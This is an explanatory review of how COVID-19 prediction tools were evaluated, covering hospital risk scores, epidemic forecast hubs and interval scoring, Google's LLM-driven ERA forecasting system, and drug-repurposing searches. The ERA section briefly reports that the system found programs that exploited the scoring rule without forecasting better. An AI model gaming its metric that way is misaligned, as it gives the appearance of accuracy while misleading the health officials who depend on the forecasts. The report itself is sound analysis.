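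| Score | Risk group | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Low | 1.5% |
| 4–8 | Intermediate | 9.5% |
| 9–14 | High | 32.8% |
| 15 or more | Very high | 63.9% |

Calibration also held up well, although 54% of these patients received steroids, compared with 12% in the original study. Knight and colleagues find the good calibration surprising because they put the death rate at 17%, down from 32% in the first wave. But their table lists 18,211 deaths, or 25% of patients. The lower figure seems to leave out 5,630 people who died after ventilation or intensive care. If the death rate fell only from 32% to 25%, it is much less surprising that the score needed no adjustment.

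The score's accuracy still varied within Britain, though the errors were small compared with the international ones. For patients with a predicted risk of 30%, the regional results imply a true risk of between roughly 27% and 39%. In December 2020, when deaths among older patients rose, the true risk for patients with that prediction was about 36%.

This test was prospective and very large, but the developers ran it themselves through the same research network. They compared the score with treating everyone and with treating no one, but not with age alone. That omission matters after the London result, especially since Wang's model, which is little more than age, came within 0.03 of the 4C score in the international data. De Jong and colleagues could test the 4C score on only six of their 27 groups of patients, because the data for the others lacked some of its inputs. Still, independent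 teams in Brazil, Canada, France, the Netherlands and Pakistan also found that it worked consistently. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* (2024) identified 242 COVID-19 scores and recommended only this one for clinical use.

A Dutch team took a similar approach with similar results. *COVID outcome prediction in the emergency department (COPE)* describes a score with six routine inputs, built on data from 5,831 first-wave patients. The score was well calibrated in second-wave patients at four hospitals, with an AUC of 0.82. One of the inputs is LDH, the measurement that caused Yan's rule to fail, so LDH could still be useful in a score built on more patients.

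### A neural network trained across hospitals

The successful scores are simple enough to work out on paper or with a basic calculator. EXAM, a more ambitious system, combined chest X-rays with vital signs and blood results to predict how much oxygen a patient would need 24 and 72 hours after arriving in the emergency room. Dayan, Roth and colleagues described it in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021). Twenty institutions around the world took part in the federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own patients and shares only the updated model settings, so patient records stay on site.

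EXAM had an average AUC above 0.92 and performed 16% better on average across the participating sites than models trained at a single site. At the largest hospital that had contributed no training data, it detected 95% of patients who died or needed mechanical ventilation within 24 hours, with a specificity of 88%. This is much stronger evidence than most imaging models had. But EXAM's AUC isn't directly comparable with the 4C score's 0.78, because it's easier to predict whether a patient will need oxygen tomorrow than whether they will die weeks later.

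### Low- and middle-income countries

Most of these tests took place in countries with well-equipped hospitals. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission in patients* (Damen, Arshi and colleagues, 2024) used World Health Organization records of 11,338 patients from India and eight African countries. The researchers could test four of the 144 models they started with. They excluded 35 for a high risk of bias and 11 for incomplete published descriptions. The other 94 needed information, such as blood results or scans, that was missing from most or all of the records. The 4C score, which needs two blood tests, was not among the four.

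The three models for predicting death ranked patients well, with AUCs of 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84. As with the QCovid models, the AUCs were probably higher because many of the patients were young adults (the median age was 43).

The model that best ranked patients by risk, from Zhang and colleagues in China, had the worst calibration. More than four times as many patients died as it predicted, and it underestimated deaths in all nine countries. A hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk under 5% could have discharged people whose true risk was around 20%.

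Wang's clinical model was one of the three, so its results can be compared directly with those in de Jong and colleagues' study. It ranked patients by risk almost equally well in both studies, with a C index of 0.77 in the first and 0.76 in the second. But for every 100 deaths it predicted, 65 patients died in the first study and 132 in the second.

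## Epidemic forecasts scored in real time and in hindsight

Forecasting has far more prospective evidence than scan reading or cough analysis, because researchers can test a forecast of next week's deaths by waiting a week and looking up the count, while testing a risk score requires a new group of patients. Researchers can also use the forecasting evidence to check how misleading tests done in hindsight can be.

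### IHME's forecasts in spring 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published its first COVID-19 forecasts on 26 March 2020. It expected about 81,000 deaths in the United States over the next four months, with a 95% range of 38,000 to 162,000. Hospitals wanted to know when they would run out of beds, and IHME gave a date for every state. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, cited the forecasts at press briefings.

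IHME used a conventional method, fitting a bell-shaped curve to each state's daily deaths. To estimate how long after distancing measures deaths would peak, it used places where they had already peaked, at first only Wuhan. The model did not represent people infecting one another, and it assumed that the measures would stay in place.

Much of the error in IHME's early forecasts came from using a bell curve, which falls as fast as it rises. If 20,000 people have died by the peak, the curve implies another 20,000 deaths afterwards. If the decline takes three times as long as the rise, about 60,000 people will die after the peak, for a total of 80,000 instead of 40,000. Deaths in the United States did fall slowly. On 8 April IHME lowered its forecast to about 60,000 deaths by 4 August, and the country passed that number before the end of April. On 4 May IHME added a model of transmission and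 raised the forecast to about 134,000. By 4 August Johns Hopkins University had counted more than 150,000 deaths.

The range in the first forecast only just included the eventual number. IHME's daily ranges were much worse. *Learning as we go* (Marchant et al., 2020) compared them with the deaths each state reported. The next day's deaths should have fallen outside a 95% range about 5% of the time, but they fell outside IHME's as much as 70% of the time. Later versions had wider ranges that included more of the outcomes, but their central estimates were no more accurate.

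### How to score a range

A forecaster can avoid being wrong by giving an enormous range, so a fair score has to penalize wide ranges as well as misses. The interval score does both. For an 80% interval, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time, the score is the interval's width plus ten points for every unit by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

| 80% interval for weekly deaths | Score if 230 people die | Score if 150 people die |
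|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 100 + 10 × 30 = 400 | 100 |
| 50 to 250 | 200 | 200 |

The wide interval scores better if 230 people die, and the narrow one scores better if 150 do. Because the penalty for a miss is multiplied by ten, raising the top of the interval by one death adds one penalty point every week but removes ten in the weeks when deaths exceed it. The two effects balance if that happens one week in ten. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by honestly reporting an interval that they believe leaves a 10% chance above it and a 10% chance below it, as an 80% interval should. For other intervals the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the share of outcomes that the interval should miss.

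The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median, the forecaster's central estimate. Its formula is

WIS = (½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)) / (K + ½),

where K is the number of intervals. Suppose both forecasters in the table gave a median of 150 and 230 people died. The narrow forecast has a WIS of (40 + 0.1 × 400)/1.5, or about 53, and the wide one has a WIS of (40 + 0.1 × 200)/1.5, or 40. If a forecaster puts the median and both ends of every interval at the same number, the WIS is just the distance between that number and the outcome. The score is therefore in deaths, and it tends to grow with the size of the epidemic. To compare forecasts made for different places and weeks, researchers divide a model's WIS by that of a baseline.

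### The US Forecast Hub

In April 2020 a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, teams submitted forecasts in a standard format with a median and 11 intervals, and the Hub stored them publicly. No other kind of COVID-19 model was tested prospectively on this scale. However, teams submitted or corrected about 6% of the files more than a day after the deadline, and the organisers relied on their word that they had only fixed coding errors.

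*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. More than 90 groups had contributed to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and 28 models, including the baseline, had enough submissions to be included. The baseline's median forecast was the latest week's number of deaths, and its intervals were based on the size of past weekly changes.

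Nine of the other 27 models failed to beat the baseline, and many of the rest beat it only at longer horizons. At one week ahead, 11 models had a lower (better) average weighted interval score than the baseline's 35.8. At four weeks, 19 beat the baseline's 70.1, and the best scored 39.9. A health department forecasting only the next week would have done about as well by repeating last week's number as by picking a model at random.

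The ensemble did best, with a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory. From late July 2020 it took the median of all eligible models at each point of the forecast, which limited the effect of any single wild forecast. Yet it produced the single most accurate forecast less often than any other model. Some team was usually closer on any given occasion, but rarely the same team. The best individual model came close to the ensemble overall, with a relative WIS of 0.63, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be.

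### Machine learning beside other methods

Mechanistic models represent how infection spreads through a population. Statistical models project patterns in past counts forward, and machine-learning models do the same with more flexible methods and usually more inputs. Many entries mixed these approaches, so the labels in the table are rough. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the 95% interval.

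| Model | Main approach | Relative WIS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Median of all eligible models | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | Mechanistic | 0.64 | 86% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Deep learning | 0.75 | 84% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Mechanistic | 0.77 | 71% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 0.78 | 77% |
| IHME-SEIR | Mechanistic, IHME's later model | 0.79 | 59% |
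| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | Mechanistic with deep learning | 0.83 | 91% |
| Baseline | Last week's number | 1.00 | 88% |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Regression with machine learning | 1.18 | 63% |

GT-DeepCOVID, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, was one of only four models with a lower average error than the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the pandemic's four phases. But two mechanistic models were clearly more accurate. IHME's later model also beat the baseline comfortably, though its forecast ranges were still much too narrow.

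DeepGLEAM allows a closer comparison because it added deep learning to the mechanistic GLEAM model. The central estimates of the two entries were equally accurate. The original's ranges were too narrow, while DeepGLEAM's 50% interval was too wide and contained 70% of outcomes. Deep learning therefore changed the width of the forecast ranges but did not make the forecasts more accurate overall. The two entries covered different numbers of weeks, and although the relative score adjusts for that, a small difference between their scores means little.

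Using more kinds of data did not guarantee better forecasts either. Ten of the 18 models that beat the baseline used something besides counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, such as demographic data or records of people's movements from phones. Four of the seven best individual models did too, nearly the same proportion. Cramer and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because the teams differed in many other ways. Measuring the effect of phone data on accuracy would require running the same model with and without them, and the Hub did not collect such experiments.

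The record is longer for influenza, for which CDC has run a forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of it. Before the pandemic, when teams forecast visits to doctors, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, no type of model was consistently ahead. CDC's ensemble was near the top every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate. They may have learned from experience, or the weaker teams may have dropped out.

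Beating the baseline was no easier for flu. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, 6 of 23 models did so in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The best result for machine learning came a year later. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models, all except Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts. *Flusion* (2024) describes it as a machine-learning model with inputs chosen to capture the season and the most recent trend. That choice relies on what epidemiologists already know about flu.

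### Rising cases and turning points

Forecasts matter most when an epidemic is about to change direction, because hospitals have to find beds and staff before patients arrive. Cramer and colleagues found that models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In the waves they examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. The ensemble's worst four-week forecasts were for a week in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models did better. The ensemble used the median of the models' forecasts, which protects against one bad model but doesn't correct a mistake that most models make.

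Deaths are also easier to forecast than infections. People die weeks after they are infected, so a rise in cases gives early warning of a rise in deaths, and nearly all the Hub's models used case counts as an input. Teams forecasting cases have no such warning. Small errors in the growth rate also compound. Cases growing by 50% a week multiply by about five in four weeks, while cases growing by 20% a week only double.

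*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline on average, and ensembles again did best. But the forecasts were worst when cases were changing quickly. As cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Lopez and colleagues concluded that even the most accurate case forecasts were unreliable in those phases, when governments most needed them.

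This problem has continued since the pandemic. In CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025), the ensemble forecast 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December, which turned out to be the peak week of the season. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* gives a rate of 13.3 admissions per 100,000 people, which would be about 45,000 admissions if applied nationwide. The rate comes from a different surveillance system, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the ensemble badly underestimated the peak.

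CDC's longer-range outlook for the same winter had a different kind of error. In August 2025 its experts expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 admissions per 100,000, but it was 2.0. They correctly predicted that the combined peak for COVID-19, flu and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) would be within 20% of the previous winter's, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the size of the COVID-19 error. The accompanying model predicted the timing of the COVID-19 peak to within about a week.

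CDC still warns readers about sudden changes. *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), dated 2 December, combines forecasts from 43 groups into a predicted range of 14,200 to 53,300 admissions for the week ending 19 December. Such a wide range seems wise after the previous December, though it may frustrate hospital managers.

### Whether forecasting failed

John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner criticized COVID-19 forecasting as a whole in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). Cripps and Tanner had also worked on the study of IHME's daily ranges. In one of the paper's examples, a model projected more than 23,000 deaths within a month if the state of Georgia reopened, but 896 people died. The three blame poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. They also object that governments used such forecasts to justify lockdowns without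 weighing the harms of lockdowns as carefully.

Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2020) that a single predicted number is nearly worthless for epidemics, because a few epidemics cause most of the deaths, and that it proves little when such a number turns out wrong. They argue that decisions should rest on the worst plausible outcomes, and that because infections multiply, acting early is justified even when nobody can forecast the spread well. This is a strong argument about whether to act against a new disease, but it is less useful to a hospital that has to decide how many nurses it needs in two weeks.

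Another defence is that forecasts can change what they predict. If a government reads that 100,000 people will die and closes schools, fewer may die, and the forecast will look wrong. Cramer and colleagues list this feedback as one of the field's difficulties. This defence is fair for projections of what would happen if nobody acted, but it can be used to excuse almost any error. It is less convincing for forecasts of deaths one or two weeks ahead, because most of the people who will die in that time are already infected.

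Most of the evidence from the Hub came after Ioannidis and colleagues first made their argument, and it supports only part of it. "Failed" reasonably describes IHME's forecasts in April 2020 and case forecasts at the start of a wave, but it is wrong for the ensemble's forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead, which had 39% less error than the baseline over a year and a half. The Hub also published ranges of outcomes instead of single numbers and kept checking models against what happened, both of which Ioannidis and colleagues recommended.

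### Google's forecasting system in a backtest

Prospective scoring is slow because a team that enters a hub in November has to wait until spring for a full season of results. A backtest takes days, since a team can run its model on last year's data, compare its forecasts with those that others submitted at the time, and publish. The Hub's public archive makes this easy, and in 2025 Google ran such a backtest with an AI system that writes forecasting programs.

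*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which Google calls Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, receives a description of the task and writes a program. A computer runs the program and scores it. A search algorithm then picks one of the programs written so far for the LLM to rewrite, favouring those with high scores but sometimes choosing ones it has rarely tried. For COVID-19, each run of the search produced about 2,000 programs.

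The winning program, not the LLM, predicts hospital admissions, and it is ordinary code that people can read and rerun. This matters because LLMs seem to be poor at forecasting epidemics directly. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 deep-learning models on regional flu data, and those based on LLMs did worse than those designed for numbers.

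Google tested ERA on the 2024–25 season by having it forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a program based on its score on the previous six weeks. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the Hub's official ensemble. The study is described as "rigorous" in the paper, which appeared in Nature in May 2026.

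ERA never chose a program by its score on the weeks the program was about to forecast. This guards against the inflated scores that come from picking the best of many models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes this risk for systems that write forecasting code. Choosing programs this way doesn't guard against a mistake in the test data that Aygün and colleagues mention in their methods section. They used the counts available on 1 May 2025 for the entire season.

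### Data that changed later

Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the first published count often differs from the final one. Suppose a state's hospitals admit 100 patients in the week before Christmas but have reported only 60 by the forecasting deadline. The next week they admit 105. Two forecasters each predict that admissions will match the latest count. The one working at the time predicts 60 and is wrong by 45. The other runs a backtest months later with the corrected count, predicts 100 and is wrong by 5, so the same method looks nine times better.

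This is a form of data leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan call temporal leakage. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) used forecasts shared by Google's team to measure how much of ERA's advantage this leakage could explain. They sorted the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much officials later revised the latest count that forecasters had at the time. In the table, a relative WIS of 1 means ERA and the official ensemble did equally well, and a lower value means ERA did better.

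| Later revision of the latest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA's error was 31% lower than the ensemble's where officials changed the count by more than a quarter, but ERA had no advantage where they barely changed it. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions account for a fifth of the total difference between the two forecasts. In those nine, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and ERA's was 88. Forecasts for 28 December 2024 alone account for 28% of the difference, and officials are especially likely to revise holiday counts.

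Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain, which may be slightly too strong. In the three-fifths of state-weeks with the smallest revisions, ERA was still 2% or 6% better, depending on whether they measured revisions in patients or in percent. State-weeks with large revisions may also differ from the others in ways that affect forecasting. Bracher and Funk did not run the cleanest test, which would be to rerun ERA with the counts as they stood each week. But their result leaves little of the reported 11%, and anyone who thinks more of it was real now needs to show evidence. They also say that matching the ensemble is itself impressive, which seems right for a machine-written program.

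The same problem affects another of Google's results. ERA wrote its own versions of eight models that other teams had submitted to the Hub, working from short public descriptions, and six of the eight beat the originals. The originals used the first counts and the copies used the later ones, so some copies might have won even if they were no better.

The abstract claims that ERA produced 14 models that outperformed the official ensemble, based on forecasts from only three dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. Google compared the eight copies, 26 hybrids of two models each, and several ideas from other AI tools with the ensemble over the same three weeks, and counted those that did better. If the ensemble happened to do badly in April, many of them would have beaten it together, so 14 wins are much weaker evidence than they sound. A press notice on AlphaGalileo, *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific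 Research*, then broadened the claim by reporting that the models outperformed the best CDC models "used during the pandemic", although the test took place about two years after the World Health Organization ended the emergency.

Google's team was unusual mainly because it was prominent. Bracher and Funk say that backtests using the Hub's archive regularly fail to reconstruct the data forecasters had at the time, and that many researchers underestimate the resulting bias. Jafari and colleagues similarly criticize deep-learning papers on flu, many of which ignored revisions and tried to forecast 24 to 60 weeks ahead, although the CDC asks for four weeks at most. A fair backtest is possible because old versions of the counts exist. Jafari and colleagues describe using only the version available on each forecast date.

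### The 2025–26 season

Google then entered the live competitions, submitting flu forecasts from November 2025 and soon adding COVID-19 and RSV. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of ERA's programs consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. These forecasts could not have used corrected counts, because the corrections did not exist yet.

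Google's claims grew stronger as the season went on. On 29 April, Google Research (2026) described its forecasts as at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Three weeks later, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) wrote in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that the forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three viruses. Bracher and Funk, who had criticized the backtest in detail, call the live result convincing.

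They see no contradiction between the two findings. In the meantime, Google had switched from picking one program to combining many. The same step made the Hub's ensemble better than its members. Forecasters' relative performance also varies a good deal from year to year.

The live result deserves much more weight than the backtest, but it has some weak points. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, was a consultant on Google's project and is an author of the paper. That matters less than it would for a private test, because the teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known and others can rescore them. RSV had no public leaderboard in April, and the ranking came from Google's internal analysis. Google also had few rivals for RSV, at least by the end of the season. CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts*, with data up to 23 May 2026, lists only four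 groups that forecast hospital admissions that week.

Google Research also computed the live rankings on a different scale, using logarithms of the counts, while the backtest used the counts themselves. On the original scale, a forecast of 1,100 admissions when the outcome is 1,000 is a hundred times worse than a forecast of 11 when the outcome is 10. On a log scale the two errors are about equal, because both forecasts are 10% too high. The log scale therefore keeps large states from dominating the total, but the change of scale means that the two seasons' scores are not directly comparable. Martinson and colleagues add a practical reason for using the log scale. When ERA optimised log-scale scores, it stopped finding programs that exploited the scoring rule without forecasting better.

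ERA's good results cover only one season. Flusion beat the flu ensemble in 2023–24, and Hines and colleagues found no type of model that stayed ahead. The winter of 2025–26 was an ordinary one for COVID-19, with a low peak and no new variant that escaped immunity on a large scale, so the forecasts were not tested against anything like Omicron. Martinson and colleagues say the system could be deployed quickly against emerging pathogens, and they cite its success with RSV, for which it had little past data. But RSV is a familiar disease that returns every year. ERA has not yet had to forecast an epidemic with as little data as IHME had in March 2020, when it could learn from only one city's completed wave.

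## Drug candidates in laboratory tests and randomised trials

Researchers can check an epidemic forecast within weeks, but a drug takes much longer because it has to pass laboratory tests and then a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get it. In 2020 computer searches produced long lists of existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. One of these drugs, baricitinib, later reduced deaths in large trials and is among the best-known successes credited to AI in the pandemic.

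### From a computed candidate to a medicine

| Stage | What researchers find out | Common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer ranking | Which molecules might act on the virus or the disease | The score does not match how tightly the molecule really binds |
| Test on a purified protein | Whether the molecule blocks its target | It binds too weakly |
| Test in infected cells | Whether it stops the virus without killing the cells | It works through a side effect, or only in one type of cell |
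| Test in animals | Whether it works in a living body | Too little reaches the lungs, or it is toxic |
| Early trials in people | Which doses are safe | The dose needed is too high |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better with the drug | They do no better |

Repurposing an existing drug for a new use is faster than developing a new one because doctors already know which doses people tolerate, but the repurposed drug still needs a randomised trial.

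Most candidates drop out because very few drugs work against a disease they weren't made for. Suppose that 3 of 3,000 existing drugs would help COVID-19 patients, and that a program picks out all three along with 5% of the rest. Its list has about 153 drugs, and about 2% of them work. If the program wrongly picked only 1% of the rest, about one drug in 11 on the list would work. For the same reason, most positive test results are wrong when a disease is rare.

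### Docking and the main protease

Many of the early searches targeted the main protease, an enzyme that cuts the virus's long protein chains into working parts. The virus can't multiply without it, and the enzyme's structure was public by February 2020, so anyone with the right software could look for a drug that would block it.

The usual method was docking, which dates from the 1980s and doesn't require machine learning. The review *Lessons Learnt from COVID-19* describes its two components, a search algorithm that tries a molecule in many positions inside the enzyme's pocket and a scoring function that estimates how well each position fits. Docking is fast enough to rank thousands of drugs because it simplifies the physics, typically by treating the protein as rigid and accounting only roughly for water. Maffucci and Contini (2020), in *In Silico Drug Repurposing for SARS-CoV-2 Main Proteinase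 and Spike Proteins*, ranked 3,000 existing drugs this way, then simulated the movement of the molecules and scored them again. They reasonably offered the results as suggestions for laboratory tests.

Another team tried to make docking more reliable by requiring three programs to agree on how a drug would sit in the pocket. *Prediction of Novel Inhibitors of the Main Protease (M-pro) of SARS-CoV-2* named seven drugs that passed, including the painkillers carprofen and celecoxib. COVID Moonshot, an open drug-discovery project, tested those two at 50 micromolar and found that carprofen reduced the enzyme's activity by 4% and celecoxib by 12%. If celecoxib binds in the simplest way, it would take about 370 micromolar to block half of the activity. Ensitrelvir, which Japan later approved, does so at about 0.013 micromolar. The three programs probably agreed because they share many simplifications.

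Guillem Macip, who had worked on that prediction, and colleagues later reviewed 61 papers that had used docking to look for existing drugs against the main protease. *Haste makes waste* reports that the drugs picked differed between papers, even when the starting collections and methods were similar, and that most papers did not validate their methods or results. When the team docked molecules already known to block the enzyme, the scores were a poor guide to how strongly each one blocked it.

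The weakness also affects drug discovery outside the pandemic. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions* calls the number of academic screening hits reported as potentially useful "embarrassingly large", and cites a shortage of people trained in early drug discovery. It also credits well-designed computer filters with removing many obviously bad compounds. Docking is more convincing when the same team then tests the compounds in the laboratory. *Shedding Light on Dark Chemical Matter* describes a search that selected seven compounds. The researchers tested four, and one blocked the protease. One in four is a good rate for this kind of search, though four is a very small sample.

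### Phospholipidosis

A drug can also pass a cell test for the wrong reason. By the summer of 2021, researchers had reported that 1,974 drugs and experimental compounds acted against the virus in the laboratory, according to Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues (2021) in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2*. Almost all of these drugs act on human proteins, so it was surprising that so many appeared to stop a new virus.

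Tummino and colleagues had started with drugs that bind to two human proteins called sigma receptors. They examined more than 50 molecules and found that how tightly a molecule bound to the receptors was a poor predictor of how well it stopped the virus. What the effective molecules had in common was that they were greasy and carried a positive charge. Drugs like this collect in the compartments where a cell breaks down fats, and fatty membranes then build up inside the cell, a known side effect called phospholipidosis. The virus copies itself inside small membrane bubbles, which this build-up may disrupt.

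The team measured phospholipidosis and the amount of virus at several doses of 16 drugs. The more phospholipidosis a dose caused, the less virus there was, and a curve fitted to all the measurements explained about 65% of the variation. An altered version of one drug that no longer bound to the sigma receptors still caused phospholipidosis and stopped the virus. Two drugs that bound to the receptors without causing phospholipidosis had no effect on the virus.

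The team treated infected mice for three days with four of the most potent of these drugs. Drug levels in the lungs were at least ten times the level that had worked in cells, but the drugs barely affected the amount of virus. Remdesivir, an antiviral drug that works differently, cut the amount of virus 100- to 1,000-fold. Most groups had only four mice, which is enough to detect an effect as large as remdesivir's but not a modest one. The researchers also gave one drug, amiodarone, for 15 days without success. They found no sign of phospholipidosis in those animals' lungs, so they can't rule out that a longer treatment would have worked.

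Twelve laboratory screens had found 310 compounds that stopped the virus in cells. Of these, 60% had the suspicious chemical properties, and 34% also resembled drugs known to cause phospholipidosis. Tummino and colleagues counted 316 clinical trials of such drugs and put their cost at more than $6 billion, which they call a rough estimate. Hydroxychloroquine and the closely related chloroquine, both malaria drugs, accounted for 57% of the trials. Doctors had other reasons for trying those two, including their effects on the immune system, so the whole cost cannot fairly be attributed to misleading cell tests.

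In *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2* (2023), Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues dispute the explanation. They tested drugs on human lung cells and thin slices of human lung, and found that the type of cell determined whether a drug stopped the virus. In the lung cells, for example, chloroquine failed but the antidepressant fluoxetine worked. The two teams disagree about the mechanism, but both sets of results mean that success in one type of cell is weak evidence that a drug will help a patient.

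Most of the 310 compounds came from laboratory screens, not from AI. But teams confirm computer predictions with the same cell tests, so phospholipidosis, a side effect that stops the virus in a dish, can make a poor prediction look correct. Researchers can now check for it early. *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs* describes tests of more than 5,000 drugs for phospholipidosis and a machine-learning model, trained on the results, that predicts which molecules will cause it.

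### Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in RECOVERY

A single British trial, RECOVERY, settled whether hydroxychloroquine helped hospital patients in less than three months. The University of Oxford runs it as a platform trial, which tests several treatments under one set of rules and can add or drop treatments as it goes. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. A doctor entered a few facts about the patient on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to a treatment or to usual care alone. Staff then filled in one follow-up form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. This took so little work that hospitals could take part during a crisis.

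The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. On 5 June the researchers stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine group because the drug had shown no benefit. Of 1,561 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 27.0% died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 patients who received usual care.

Eleven days later they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The death rate was 22.9% among the 2,104 patients who received it and 25.7% among the 4,321 who did not. The benefit was greatest for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the steroid and 41.4% without it. Among patients who did not need oxygen, more died with the steroid (17.8%) than without it (14.0%). That difference could have been due to chance, but it was a good reason not to give the drug to everyone.

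Trials of hydroxychloroquine started all over the world at the same time, but most were too small to detect a difference of two or three percentage points in deaths. RECOVERY could detect a difference that small because British hospitals enrolled their patients in the same trial. For dexamethasone, 176 hospitals took part. Researchers could test AI tools for hospitals in much the same way.

### How BenevolentAI chose baricitinib

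Baricitinib is a rheumatoid arthritis pill made by Eli Lilly. It blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that pass on inflammatory signals inside cells. Staff at BenevolentAI proposed it for COVID-19 in a letter to The Lancet in February 2020. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) gives a full account of their search.

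The company used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network. Each point is a drug, protein, disease or biological process, and each link is a relationship, such as "this drug blocks this protein". Much of the graph came from existing databases. Software that reads scientific papers supplied almost a fifth of the links, and in January 2020 it added about 40,000 more on coronaviruses.

Staff then searched the graph for the human proteins most closely linked to the virus's activity and found 556. They examined how these proteins interact and enlarged or trimmed the network three times, using literature searches on topics they chose. One cluster in the final network contained 31 proteins involved in endocytosis, the process by which cells swallow material from outside. The staff guessed that the virus was using this process to enter cells. They searched the graph for approved drugs that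 act on both this cluster and inflammatory signals, and found 16.

People chose baricitinib from the 16 drugs by checking whether a normal dose would put enough of the drug in the blood. The table shows part of that reasoning for the three drugs that bound most tightly to AAK1, a protein that helps control endocytosis, with concentrations in nanomolar (nM).

| Drug | Needed to occupy half the AAK1 in a test tube | Loss of strength in cells | Peak in the blood at a normal dose |
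|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 11 nM | 1 to 5 times | 8 nM |
| Baricitinib | 13 nM | 2 to 5 times | 68 nM |
| Fedratinib | 35 nM | 30 to 100 times | 170 nM |

Baricitinib needs an estimated concentration of 26 to 66 nM to work in cells, which a normal dose just reaches. The estimate for fedratinib is more than 1,000 nM. Sunitinib is too weak against AAK1 and far too weak against the inflammatory signals. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their method of estimating potency in cells is not very accurate, but it gave them a practical reason to prefer baricitinib.

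BenevolentAI predicted that baricitinib would calm the immune overreaction that was killing patients and also make it harder for the virus to enter cells. Smith and colleagues say the search took 48 hours.

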